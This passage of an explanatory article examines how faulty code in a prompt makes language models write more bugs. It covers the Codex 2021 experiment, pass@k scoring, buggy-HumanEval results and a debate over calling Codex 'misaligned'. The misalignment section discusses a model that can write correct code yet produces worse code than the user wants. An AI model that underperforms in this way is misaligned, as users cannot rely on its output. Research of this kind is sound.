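# How bugs already in the prompt affect the code that language models write

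## What the finding is, and what could explain it

Language models that write code do so by continuing a text. That text usually includes code that somebody has already written, and some of it may be wrong. Suppose a file holds this finished Python function:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    """Return 1 + 2 + ... + n."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total
```

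Python's `range` stops one short of its second number, so the loop needs the `+ 1` to reach n. With it, `sum_to(4)` returns 10. With `range(1, n)` the function still runs without complaint but returns 6, which is an off-by-one error. Now a model has to write the next function in the file, starting from this:

```python
def squares(n):
    """Return the squares of 1, 2, ..., n as a list."""
```

The task is the same whichever version of `sum_to` comes before it, and `squares` does not need to call `sum_to`. A competent programmer would write the same `squares` either way, perhaps after fixing `sum_to`.

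Language models write incorrect code more often when the code in their input already contains mistakes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* for Codex, which OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub. Later studies have looked for the same effect in unfinished functions, real projects and models' own earlier work. The term *buggy context* covers any faulty code in the model's input, wherever it appears and whoever wrote it.

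### How a model produces code

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens so far (the context). A sampling procedure picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn.

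In the example, whether `squares` is correct depends almost entirely on the token the model writes after `range(1, n`. A closing bracket makes the function wrong, while the start of `+ 1` makes it right. Buggy context causes errors by making the wrong token more likely at steps like this one. If the faulty `sum_to` raised the probability of the closing bracket from 5% to 20% (invented figures), three more samples in every twenty would fail.

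The procedure treats reliable and unreliable text the same way. The docstring (the quoted description under the function's header), the correct lines and the faulty lines all enter as tokens, and the model's own output joins them as it is generated. The training objective also has no term for correctness. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained on next-token prediction will generate code as similar as possible to its training data, which may not be the most helpful code it could produce.

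All this describes a base model, one trained only to predict the next token. Most users never use one, as developers usually train it further. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a long survey of code models, describes the methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of inputs and desired outputs. In reinforcement learning, it learns to produce outputs that earn a high reward, often scored by a second model trained on human preferences. An instruction-tuned model has been trained in such ways to follow requests. It still produces one token at a time, but a request for correct code should influence its output more, relative to the code already in the prompt, than it would in a base model.

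A thinking model is trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning tokens enter the context like any others. If the model wrote that `sum_to` stops too early, that sentence would sit between the faulty function and the new one. Whether a given model writes such a sentence unprompted has to be tested.

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a repository on its own. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop behind it. A surrounding program sends the model the task and checks the response for tool calls, such as a request to open a file or run the tests. It carries these out, adds the response and the results to the record, and queries the model again. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program must rebuild the context each time. Ark, a small research agent that Valente (2026) built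 to document this design in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, resends the task, a summary of what it has read and searched, and its four most recent steps. An agent's mistake from ten steps ago may therefore have dropped out of the context, but if it was written to a file, it comes back the next time the agent opens that file. The agent can also run the tests and see which ones fail, which a model writing in a single pass cannot do.

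### HumanEval and pass@k

Several of the experiments measure code quality with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues released with Codex. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of the training data, already held solutions to many published exercises. Each problem has a function header, a docstring, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which run the function on a known input and check the result (for example, `squares(3)` must return `[1, 4, 9]`). The model gets the header and docstring and writes the body. The completed function counts as correct if it passes every test. Comparing its text with the reference solution would work poorly, since many different programs do the same job.

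The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes. To estimate it, the experimenter draws n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the number c that pass, and averages over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible draws of k samples that contain only failures. If a problem has n = 5 samples, of which c = 2 pass, and k = 2, then 3 of the 10 possible draws contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A second problem with no passing samples would contribute 0, making pass@2 over the two problems 0.35. Chen and colleagues reject calculating the estimate directly from the pass rate, which for the first problem would give 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, because this method is biased and gives too low a result on average.

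For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, which is 0.4 here. This is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled program passes all the tests for its task, and it best suits a coding assistant that offers one suggestion at a time. An experimenter can measure the effect of buggy context by giving the same model the same tasks after correct code and after faulty code, then comparing the two pass@1 values. The difference shows how much more often the model fails after faulty code, but not whether it failed by copying the off-by-one loop or by making an unrelated mistake.

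HumanEval is an old benchmark. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports that success rates on it have risen from single digits to over 95%, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, counts even the stricter version, HumanEval+, among the benchmarks that serve only to connect new work with earlier work. High scores matter less when comparing a model with itself than when ranking models, because a score of 95% leaves plenty of room to fall. A bigger problem is the overlap between popular benchmarks and open training data, which *Beyond Passing Tests* also describes. A model that has memorised a solution may write it out regardless of any bugs in the prompt, in which case the experiment would understate their effect.

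### Where the faulty code stands

Faulty code can reach the model from earlier finished functions, the opening lines of the function it must complete, other files in the repository, or its own earlier output.

The wrong `sum_to` is a *faulty example*, a finished but wrong function placed before a separate task. The model can still write a correct `squares` below it, so the faulty code does not force the model to fail.

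A *buggy prefix* leaves less freedom. Here the faulty lines are the opening of the very function the model must complete:

```python
def squares(n):
    """Return the squares of 1, 2, ..., n as a list."""
    result = []
    for i in range(1, n):
```

The natural continuation appends `i * i` and returns the list, which lacks its last entry. For positive n, a continuation could still fix this by adding `n * n` after the loop, but few people would write it that way. If the opening lines had included a bare `return []` before the loop, no continuation could work without defining the function again. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that covers both cases. Suppose a prefix s followed by a completion c satisfies a specification h. A potential bug is a small edit that turns s into s′, such that s′ followed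 by the same c no longer satisfies h. It is only *potentially* a bug because some other completion may still satisfy h.

Faulty code in other files of the repository reaches the model less directly. Robbes and colleagues explain that with a completion tool, the editor often selects the context in advance, whereas an agent can fetch files through its own tool calls. The faulty file may be thousands of tokens away from the new code, or may never enter the context. If the file does enter the context, following it is not obviously a mistake, because new code often has to call the existing code or match its conventions.

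The bugs may also come from the model's own earlier output, such as the previous line, a previous answer in a conversation or an edit an agent made an hour ago. Selection effects then make it hard to tell whether early errors cause later ones. Models make more mistakes on hard tasks, so a run with early errors is probably on a hard task, and later errors would be more frequent in it even if the early ones had no influence. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the mistakes at random.

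A result for bugs in one part of the prompt doesn't necessarily hold for bugs in another. Pass@1 may fall steeply after a buggy prefix only because few correct continuations remain, in which case the fall wouldn't help predict what happens after a wrong function higher up in the file. Similarly, a small effect from a faulty example is weak evidence about an agent, which may reread its own bad edit many times but may also see the test that the edit broke.

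### Five candidate explanations

The explanations matter because they call for different remedies. If the model is matching the apparent skill of the author, a different description of the author might help. If it is copying a buggy loop, somebody has to remove or correct the loop. If it fails because it must build on broken lines, it needs to be allowed to rewrite them.

*Competence inference* is the explanation that the model estimates the author's skill from the context and writes at that level. Andreas makes the general argument that a good predictor has to infer properties of the context's likely author, because a training corpus mixes many authors who contradict one another, while each document is mostly consistent with its own author. The inferred properties then shape what the model writes. If this explanation is right, the wrong `sum_to` is evidence of a careless programmer, whose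 next function will probably contain a mistake too, though not necessarily the same one. Andreas writes about beliefs, desires and intentions, so extending the argument to programming skill is a further assumption.

In *template copying*, the model reuses a specific faulty pattern it has just seen, without any such estimate of the author. A known mechanism could do this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes components of the network that search the context for an earlier place resembling the current one and copy what came next there. In `sum_to`, a closing bracket came after `range(1, n`, so these components could copy that bracket into a new loop. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), the match can be approximate, so the new loop would not have to repeat the old one exactly.

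*Obstruction* means that the faulty lines make it harder or impossible to write a correct program by continuing from them. Even an excellent programmer would have this problem if they couldn't delete those lines. For this reason, Dinh and colleagues do not require a solution to keep the faulty prefix.

The *unfamiliar input* explanation is that faulty code lowers performance simply because it is unlike the training data. Chen and colleagues raise this as a possible objection to their own result. However, *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) notes that public repositories, the source of much training data, are known to contain buggy code. The explanation is therefore less plausible for bugs that programmers often write, such as off-by-one loops, than for bugs that are probably rare, such as a summing loop in which somebody has mechanically swapped the plus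 for a minus.

A *memorised bug* is a faulty line that the model reproduces from its training data, whether or not the context contains a fault. Memorisation is a rival explanation for faulty output, because the surrounding code may be entirely correct and serve only to identify a project the model has seen before. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) explains that the wrong version of a line may be more common in training data because a bug enters a project before its fix does, and copies made in between can keep it.

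Each explanation makes at least one prediction that the others, taken alone, do not.

| Explanation | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|
| Competence inference | Correct code with familiar signs of a weak author, such as a comment admitting confusion, also lowers pass@1. |
| Template copying | The new errors repeat the pattern in the context. After the faulty `sum_to`, `squares` suffers, but a task with no counting loop does not. |
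| Obstruction | The harm disappears once the model may replace the faulty lines, even if they stay in its input. |
| Unfamiliar input | Correct code that is just as rare in the training data does just as much harm. |
| Memorised bug | The same faulty line appears after correct context too, chiefly where the training data contained it. |

Several of these explanations can apply at once, and a single experiment rarely tests more than one or two. Putting a faulty example in the prompt rules out obstruction, because the new function starts from a clean header. If pass@1 still falls, competence inference, template copying and unfamiliar input could each explain the drop. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to "complete confused code with confused code", which a model could do either by inferring skill or merely by copying.

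## The 2021 Codex experiment: wrong functions shown before a new task

Besides their prediction about confused code, Chen and colleagues expected Codex to follow insecure code with more insecure code, and biased code with more biased code, even when it could write better code. They were looking for problems that would persist in more capable models, because they thought those would become the most serious in the long term, even if they did little harm in 2021. The test with faulty code appears in an appendix to the Codex paper.

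### The design

The experiment used 158 HumanEval problems, compared with 164 in the main benchmark. Chen and colleagues took the first 30 in alphabetical order of function name and wrote one subtly wrong solution for each. Every problem already had a reference solution, so they had a correct and a faulty version of each of the 30 functions.

Every prompt ended with the header and docstring of the task to be solved. In two of the three conditions, the prompt began with three finished functions, whose bodies were either all correct or all subtly wrong. In the third, it had no examples. Chen and colleagues drew the examples at random from the 30, excluding the current task. They ran Codex models of different sizes on all 158 tasks and compared how well each model did in the three conditions.

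In some of the prompts, Chen and colleagues also inserted a comment just before the task telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

The experiment used a sampling temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens, and at 0.2 the model rarely departs from its most likely continuation. Elsewhere in the paper, 0.2 gave the best pass@1 for a Codex model with 679 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). When the model writes a wrong program at this setting, it is usually because it gave the wrong code a high probability, not because of an unlucky sample.

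The comparison is fair in most respects. Every condition uses the same tasks, so task difficulty cannot explain a difference in results. The correct and faulty prompts also have the same layout. A memorised bug should appear after both correct and faulty examples, so memorisation cannot easily explain a gap between the two.

However, the examples were either all correct or all wrong, so the experiment did not measure how much harm a single wrong example does. A real file is more likely to contain one faulty function among several good ones. Three pairs of docstring and solution also resemble few-shot prompting, in which users give the model a few worked examples to show what kind of answer they want. Someone given three subtly wrong solutions in that format might reasonably wonder whether the user wanted wrong solutions, perhaps for a debugging exercise. The instruction to write correct code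 should remove that doubt.

### What the faulty examples looked like

The paper prints one complete prompt with bugs in it. One of its three examples is `anti_shuffle`, which should sort the letters within each word of a string while leaving the words in their places. The docstring gives `'Hello !!!Wdlor'` as the right answer for `'Hello World!!!'`. With the docstring left out, the faulty version is:

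```python
def anti_shuffle(s):
    return " ".join(["".join(sorted(list(s))) for i in s.split(" ")])
```

The code splits the string `s` at its spaces and loops over the pieces, calling each one `i`. It should sort `i`, but it sorts `s` instead. For `'Hello World!!!'`, it therefore sorts all fourteen characters, including the space, twice, once for each word. The result is `' !!!HWdellloor  !!!HWdellloor'`.

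When the input is a single word, `s` and `i` are the same and the function works. Two of the three cases in the docstring are single words, so a programmer who tried only those would not notice the bug. It is one wrong letter, a mistake a person could plausibly make.

Another example, `bf`, takes the names of two planets and should return the planets between them. The faulty version handles only the case where the first planet is closer to the Sun. Given Earth and Mercury, it returns an empty result, although its docstring gives Venus as the answer. This bug is a missing case, so it has little in common with the wrong variable in `anti_shuffle`.

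The third example, `count_up_to`, should return the prime numbers below n, but its last line, `return x if is_prime(x)`, is not valid Python because the conditional expression has no `else`. The file would not run at all. Chen and colleagues say that they designed the bugs to resemble common ones, in code that compiles and often runs without errors but gives a wrong answer. Either the printed line differs from the one used in the experiment, or at least one of the 30 faulty solutions does not fit that description. One invalid example would have little effect on the overall result, since with three random draws from 30 it would appear in only about one prompt in ten. The effect would be larger if several of the others were also invalid.

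After these three functions, the prompt asks for `smallest_change`, which should count how many elements of a list must change for the list to read the same in both directions. None of the three bugs has an obvious counterpart in that task, so simple template copying would not easily explain a failure. A looser kind of copying could explain one, for example if the model repeated a pattern of leaving out the second of two cases. Chen and colleagues do not sort the new errors by type, so we cannot tell from their results how often either kind of copying happened.

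### The results

Chen and colleagues report that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtly wrong examples, and that this gap grew with model size. The instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not fix the problem. Codex also wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained no examples. The paper presents these results as curves and gives no percentages in its discussion.

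The last result affects how to read the first. "Capable of" here means what the model achieved after correct examples, so it must have done better with correct examples than with none. The gap between correct and faulty examples therefore includes the benefit of the correct ones as well as any harm from the faulty ones. Suppose a model passes 20% of tasks with no examples, 26% after correct ones and 18% after faulty ones (invented figures). The gap is 8 points, but the faulty examples lowered the pass rate by only 2 points compared with no examples.

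The 8-point difference matters to a developer deciding whether to fix the earlier faulty functions, and the 2-point difference to one deciding whether to cut them from the prompt.

The instruction's weak effect is not very surprising, because these Codex models were base models, and to a base model a comment is just part of the file. The comment may also have been slightly less effective because it mentions that the previous code might contain bugs.

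### What a growing gap means

The size trend is the experiment's most striking claim, since most weaknesses of language models shrink as the models grow. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind and summarised the paper in his *Alignment Newsletter*, suggested that larger models are better at picking up the correlation between earlier buggy code and later buggy code. This is plausible, because a small model that cannot distinguish the faulty `anti_shuffle` from the correct one would tend to continue both in the same way.

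But a gap measured in percentage points can be wider for a larger model even if that model is no more sensitive to faulty examples. Suppose a small model passes 10% of tasks after correct examples and 6% after faulty ones, while a large model passes 50% and 30%. The gap grows from 4 points to 20, but each model's pass rate after faulty examples is three fifths of its rate after correct ones.

One simple way to get this pattern is to assume that faulty context spoils a fixed share of the programs that would otherwise have been correct. If a model's pass rate after correct examples is p and the share spoiled is q, then its pass rate after faulty examples is p(1 − q), and the gap is

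$$p - p(1-q) = pq.$$

With q fixed, the gap rises in proportion to p. Larger models lose more programs because they have more correct programs to lose.

The table below illustrates how strong this effect could be. The pass@1 values are the standard HumanEval scores that Chen and colleagues report in the Codex paper, without any examples. The other two columns are invented and assume that faulty context makes 40% of otherwise correct programs wrong at every model size.

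| Codex size (parameters) | Ordinary pass@1 | With 40% of successes spoiled | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.8 |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 4.9% | 3.3 |
| 679 million | 16.2% | 9.7% | 6.5 |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 17.3% | 11.5 |

The gap grows more than tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, although the assumed sensitivity is the same at every size. The smallest model could have lost only 2 points even if faulty examples had destroyed all its successes, so some growth in the gap was close to inevitable. Showing that larger models are more sensitive, in the sense of this simple model, would require evidence that the share of lost successes rises with size, but Chen and colleagues describe only a growing gap.

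The reported trend is consistent with constant sensitivity, but also with larger models being more sensitive, because the same numbers give different answers depending on how the effect is measured. Moving from 10% to 6% cuts the small model's odds (successes divided by failures) by a factor of 1.7, while moving from 50% to 30% cuts the large model's odds by a factor of 2.3, so the large model is more affected by this measure.

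McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) discuss the Codex result in *Inverse Scaling*, a paper about tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. They note that larger models wrote more correct code even when the prompt contained subtle bugs, so the result is not a reason to choose a smaller model for work on a buggy file. However, the larger models did worse relative to their performance on prompts without bugs. The paper describes this as a growing gap, so the ratio between the two did not necessarily fall. It defines inverse scaling as worse performance on the task itself, which makes the Codex result a borderline case.

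The gap may also widen because larger models gain more from good examples. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested code models on HumanEval with and without a long prompt made of 14 fictional conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. The prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. If correct functions work in a similar way, the gap between the two Codex curves could grow because the upper one rises faster, even if the bugs do no more harm to larger models. Comparing the faulty examples with the empty prompt at each model size would help to separate these possibilities.

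Chen and colleagues write that the problem would probably persist, and even get worse, with more data, more parameters and longer training. McKenzie and colleagues classify the Codex result as "unwanted imitation", meaning that the model reproduces patterns in its training data that users do not want. However, they say that trends of this kind are hard to predict. Larger models might learn when to give more weight to the prompt, or they might reproduce the training data more faithfully.

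Their own contest shows how unstable such trends can be. It produced 11 prize-winning tasks on which larger models did worse. When other researchers tried these tasks on PaLM, a series of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters, performance on 7 of the 11 began to improve again at the largest sizes. Only one of the winners, a logic task called Modus Tollens, was a case of unwanted imitation, and GPT-4 did better on it than earlier models had. A trend measured only up to 12 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence about much larger models.

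### The argument that Codex is misaligned

Chen and colleagues conclude that bugs in the prompt lower the score, and they also call this result a case of misalignment. They informally describe a system as misaligned if it is "capable" of doing something we want but "chooses" not to, whereas a system that lacks the ability is just incompetent. The quotation marks are theirs, and they admit that it is unclear to what extent, if any, a model like Codex has intentions.

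To get something they can measure, they replace intention with conditions on behaviour. A model is intent misaligned if it produces output B in some case where the user would prefer output A, and two further things are true:

- it is capable of producing A instead;
- it is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

Chen and colleagues define "capable" broadly. A model is capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, or altering its internals. Any other method also counts if it draws out an ability the model already has rather than adding a new one. A model is also capable of a task if it can do another task that requires the same ability. They present these as sufficient conditions and say in a footnote that the definition has various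 problems.

In the experiment, A is correct code and B is buggy code. The argument then needs three premises.

**Codex wrote worse code than the user wanted.** The results support this directly, because users of coding tools nearly always want code that works, and in the prompts with the added comment the user says so.

Chen and colleagues infer from Codex's lower rate of bugs after high-quality examples that it was capable of writing better code. This meets their definition of capability, because changing the examples is a way of changing the prompt. The paper's fine-tuning results also give some support. Training the 12-billion-parameter model further on correctly implemented standalone functions raised its pass@1 from 28.8% to 37.7%, although that training may also have taught it something new.

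The definition of misalignment sets a low bar. If a better prompt gets better code out of a model, the model counts as "capable" of that code, and any worse result can count as misaligned. Chen and colleagues can therefore say that Codex falls short of alignment even when the prompt contains no examples. They had expected this, because programmers on GitHub write some bugs, and a model that imitates their code should do the same even without bugs in the prompt.

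Chen and colleagues raise another weak point in the premise, which they call probably the most important subtlety. Under the definition, a model is misaligned only if it could have produced correct code in the situation it was actually in. If the unfamiliar-input explanation is right, the faulty examples may have left it unable to do so, which would be a failure of robustness and not misalignment.

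They reply that this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they designed the bugs to be of common kinds, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. The wrong letter in `anti_shuffle` fits that description well, but the invalid line in `count_up_to` does not. The reply is reasonable for each bug separately but less convincing for the whole prompt, because three functions in a row that each contradict the examples in their own docstrings may be rare even if each bug is common.

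Chen and colleagues could have checked this directly by using the model's own probabilities to choose correct examples as improbable as the faulty ones. They report no such comparison, so their reply rests on a judgement about what GitHub contains. That judgement is probably right for most of the bugs, but the experiment does not show how much of the gap unfamiliarity explains.

Chen and colleagues conclude that Codex can distinguish users who want buggy code from users who do not. They told the model to write correct code, and they assume that it could easily be fine-tuned to detect such an instruction. They did not do the fine-tuning.

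The assumption is almost certainly true, but partly because it requires so little. The comment is a fixed string that a simple text search could find. A model could learn to answer "yes" whenever the string appears without connecting it to the quality of the code it writes next. The assumption would then hold even for a very small model that solves 2% of the problems.

It would be more informative to fine-tune the model on a few prompts in which faulty examples and the comment come before a correct solution. If the gap then closed on new tasks, this would show that the model could link the instruction to its own code and write good code despite the faulty context. If the gap remained, at least one of the two premises about capability would be in doubt.

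OpenAI's *code-align-evals-data* (2021), the test files released with the paper, includes tasks called `find_bug` that could help test whether Codex could tell that the examples were wrong. In each task, the model is given a solution with a single bug and must print the line that contains it. Chen and colleagues' case would be much stronger if the model did this well and still wrote worse code after faulty examples. However, their appendix describes only the experiment with examples in the prompt and gives no scores for finding the bugs.

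On the definition as written, the case for misalignment is fairly good, provided that unfamiliar input isn't the main cause of the worse code. But the definition doesn't specify how the model comes to write worse code. A model would meet the conditions if it inferred the programmer's skill from the earlier functions, or if it just copied them as templates. Direct tests of whether models infer skill came later and used other experimental designs.

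### Whether the word fits a text predictor

Some readers objected to the word. Shah had praised the experiment because it seemed to capture what people fear from dangerous AI systems, which would "know" how to do what we want but would not be "motivated" to do it. A commenter on the newsletter replied that this ascribes too much agency to the model. The commenter thought a model like GPT-3 is better understood as a simulator of the processes that produce text. It is trained to produce the most probable continuation, not to work out what the user meant, so it should follow buggy code with more buggy code. The commenter added that people who are good at using such models have learned to write their prompts accordingly.

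Rohin Shah answered that the purpose of the training did not matter: "I care whether it solves my problem." He compared the case with reward misspecification, where designers reward the wrong thing and the system learns to deliver it. Those systems also do exactly what their training encouraged, and people still call them misaligned. He also denied ascribing goals to Codex. He meant that it had no motivation to help the user, which does not imply that it was motivated to do something else.

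The commenter then said that the behaviour seemed too obvious to be called misalignment. Most well-known cases of misspecified rewards involve a surprising loophole, whereas anyone who understood that Codex predicts the most probable next token would expect it to continue buggy code with buggy code. Shah did not think obviousness mattered, since an obviously harmful system can also be misaligned. The commenter eventually accepted the term and had no objection to the wording of the paper's appendix, which defines "capable" and "chooses" in practical terms.

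The two sides disagreed mainly about the standard for judging Codex. Codex met its training objective but did not do what the user wanted, and Chen and colleagues' definition is based on what the user wants. The definition can therefore apply even if the simulator view is entirely correct. The simulator view is still a useful warning against concluding that the model had a hidden aim of producing bugs. Words like "deliberately", which Chen and colleagues use in quotation marks, could suggest such an aim, but nothing in the experiment points to one.

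The commenter also mentioned a hopeful side of the simulator view, which is that if a model has no aims of its own, changing the prompt may be enough to change its behaviour. The Codex results give this idea mixed support. Replacing the faulty functions with correct ones worked, but asking for correct code in a comment did very little.

### How far the result carries over to later models

The closest follow-up from the same year is by Askell and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Codex paper. They note that they used a prompt in ordinary language, whereas Chen and colleagues used code examples of high and low quality. Their version of the HumanEval task also had the fictional assistant say that it had tested the function and knew it to be correct. The improvement in the largest models could come from that claim, from the 14 conversations or from the change of format, and it does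 not show how faulty code would have affected those models.

The models that most people use today differ from Codex in training as well as size. Chen and colleagues listed several possible remedies: removing buggy code from the training data, labelling the data by quality, fine-tuning on code that had passed formal checks, and training the model on human judgements of whether its code was correct and helpful. Training on human preferences has since become a standard step. The forecast that the problem would grow applied to larger models of the same kind, so a later model that ignored faulty examples would not disprove it, because the remedies might explain the improvement.

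For the same reason, the 2021 result may no longer hold at its original strength. It is good evidence that base models with up to 12 billion parameters wrote worse code after three wrong functions than after three correct ones. Two years later, Dinh and colleagues used HumanEval to test a harder situation, in which the bug is in the unfinished code that the model has to complete.

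## Controlled tests with faults near the point of completion

One of the HumanEval problems, `below_zero`, concerns a bank account that starts empty. Given a list of deposits and withdrawals, the function should return `True` if the balance ever falls below zero and `False` otherwise. Suppose a programmer has written this much:

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
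        balance -= op
```

The last line should be `balance += op`. After the correct line, the usual ending would be:

```python
        if balance < 0:
            return True
    return False
```

After the faulty line, the same ending gives wrong answers. For `below_zero([1, 2])`, which describes two deposits, the balance goes to −1 at the first step and the function returns `True`. Dinh and colleagues open their paper with this case, in which they gave the faulty line to CodeGen-2B, a 2-billion-parameter code model from Salesforce. The model wrote a different ending than it had after the correct line, but the function still failed on `[1, 2]`.

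The code can still be completed correctly. The faulty loop tracks the balance with its sign reversed, so `if balance > 0` would detect every overdraft. This ending is no longer than the usual one, but it looks like a mistake. Most programmers who spotted the problem would instead change `-=` back to `+=`, which a model that can only add text after the prefix cannot do.

Dinh and colleagues call `-=` a potential bug because the usual ending fails after it, so the label depends on the reference solution. If the reference had reversed the sign on purpose and tested for `balance > 0`, `+=` would be the potential bug. They accept this because they assume their reference code is close to what people would normally prefer to write.

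### How Dinh and colleagues built the tests

The buggy-HumanEval dataset contains altered versions of the reference solutions to HumanEval problems. Each altered program has one operator replaced with its opposite, such as `+` with `-` or `==` with `!=`, and fails at least one test. The program is cut off after the altered line, and again after each later line except the last, so a single bug can produce several prefixes of different lengths. For comparison, the correct solution is cut at the same lines.

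This produced 1,896 buggy prefixes from 107 problems. One problem accounts for 180 of them and several others for only one each, so Dinh and colleagues averaged the scores within each problem before averaging across problems. The 107 problems are harder than HumanEval as a whole. Their reference solutions average 8.2 lines, compared with 2.9 for the problems that yielded no prefixes.

A companion dataset, buggy-FixEval, contains real mistakes from programming contests. Dinh and colleagues paired a rejected submission with the same user's later accepted submission for the same problem, and used the first halves as the buggy and correct prefixes. They used only the easiest contest problems. They also required the two halves to differ by fewer than 20 character edits, so that the difference was probably a bug fix and not a new attempt.

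In one of these problems, the program has to form plurals in an invented language, adding "es" to words that end in "s" and "s" to all others. One contestant made a more natural mistake than reversing an operator. The contestant's line `if s[len(s)-1] != s:` compares the last letter with the whole word `s` instead of the letter `"s"`. This condition is true for every word longer than one letter, so the program adds "s" to all of them and turns "bus" into "buss".

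Dinh and colleagues started with 492 pairs and discarded 200 after reading them. They discarded 141 of these because the faulty prefix contained no loop, condition or output, so a model could have ignored it. They kept 25 pairs in which the faulty prefix was already certain to print a wrong answer for some input. A continuation cannot undo printed output, so about one in twelve of the remaining 292 faulty prefixes had no correct continuation.

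### The scores

All the models were base models. The table gives pass@1 in percent. In the "no prefix" condition, the model got the problem description and the function header or, for the contest problems, the lines that read the input.

| Model | buggy-HumanEval: correct prefix | Buggy prefix | No prefix | buggy-FixEval: correct prefix | Buggy prefix | No prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 27.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
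| CodeGen-2B | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 37.8 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| CodeGen-16B | 68.9 | 4.4 | 20.2 | 49.4 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
| InCoder-1B | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 24.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| InCoder-6B | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 32.3 | 1.8 | 6.4 |

Reversing one operator in the partial code cut CodeGen-2B's score from 54.9% to 3.1%. Without any partial code, the same model solved 9.3% of the problems. Dinh and colleagues argue that a good model should treat partial code as a hint and at worst discard it, so buggy partial code should never be worse than none. On both datasets, every model did worse with buggy partial code than with none.

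Across the three CodeGen models, the gap between results with correct and buggy prefixes grows with model size, but sensitivity, the share of successes lost, does not. On buggy-HumanEval, the gap rises from 42 points for the smallest model to 65 for the largest, while the share lost falls slightly, from 98% to 94%. On buggy-FixEval, the gap rises from 25 to 41 points, while the share lost falls from 91% to 84%.

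### Most completions did not change

Dinh and colleagues kept a buggy prefix only if the reference ending failed after it. A model that would write the reference ending after the correct prefix therefore always fails if it writes the same ending after the buggy one. For this reason, the fall to 3.1% does not measure how strongly bad code makes a model write more bad code.

In 90% of the cases where CodeGen-2B succeeded after the correct prefix and failed after the buggy one, its most frequent completion was exactly the same for both prefixes. One example is `has_close_elements`, a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The reference solution goes through all pairs of positions with two nested loops and calculates a distance only if the positions differ (`idx != idx2`). In the buggy prefix this condition is `idx == idx2`, so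 the code compares each number only with itself and the distance is always zero. CodeGen-2B's completion usually still returned `True` if the distance was below the threshold, as it did after the correct prefix. The finished function therefore returns `True` for almost any list.

The model wrote what it would have written for a competent author, and the result failed because the existing code was wrong. This is nearly the opposite of what competence inference predicts, which is that the model would take the wrong operator as a sign of a careless author and write worse code itself. Dinh and colleagues suggest that the model either ignored small changes in the code or fell back on common patterns from its training data. They note that the model reacted too little to a change in its input, while most research on robustness is about models that overreact to trivial changes.

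In a further test, Dinh and colleagues took the endings that CodeGen-2B had written after buggy prefixes and attached them to the correct prefixes instead. On buggy-HumanEval, this raised the pass rate from 3.1% to 40.8%, compared with 54.9% for endings written after the correct prefixes. The swapped endings therefore passed about three quarters as often as the model's usual ones. The remaining 14 percentage points could come from endings that really were worse, or from attempts to work around the bug, since an ending such as `if balance > 0` would fail after the correct prefix. Competence inference could explain at most 14 points of the 52-point loss.

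On buggy-FixEval, the same swap raised the score only from 4.3% to 4.6%. Dinh and colleagues treat the swap as evidence that models fail to react to the bug, but this figure doesn't fit that reading. If the models had written their usual endings despite the bugs, those endings should have scored close to 37.8% on the correct prefixes. The first halves of two submissions may stop at different points, so an ending written for one might not fit the other. Or the contestants' mistakes may have changed what the model wrote more than a reversed operator did. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, so the finding that models are insensitive to bugs is solid only for the artificial ones.

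The model sometimes recovered. After `if idx == idx2:`, one of its completions was `continue`, which skips the comparison of a number with itself, and the rest of the function then compared the other pairs correctly. In general, CodeGen-2B performed best when the bug was on or near the last line of the prefix. Dinh and colleagues do not explain this, but the `continue` example suggests a reason. One word is enough to repair the logic immediately after the wrong condition, but once the next line has calculated a distance on the wrong branch, a repair needs longer and more unusual code.

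### Three remedies and what they cost

Dinh and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the damage without retraining the model. The simplest is to delete the partial code and start again from the description, but this also discards any useful code.

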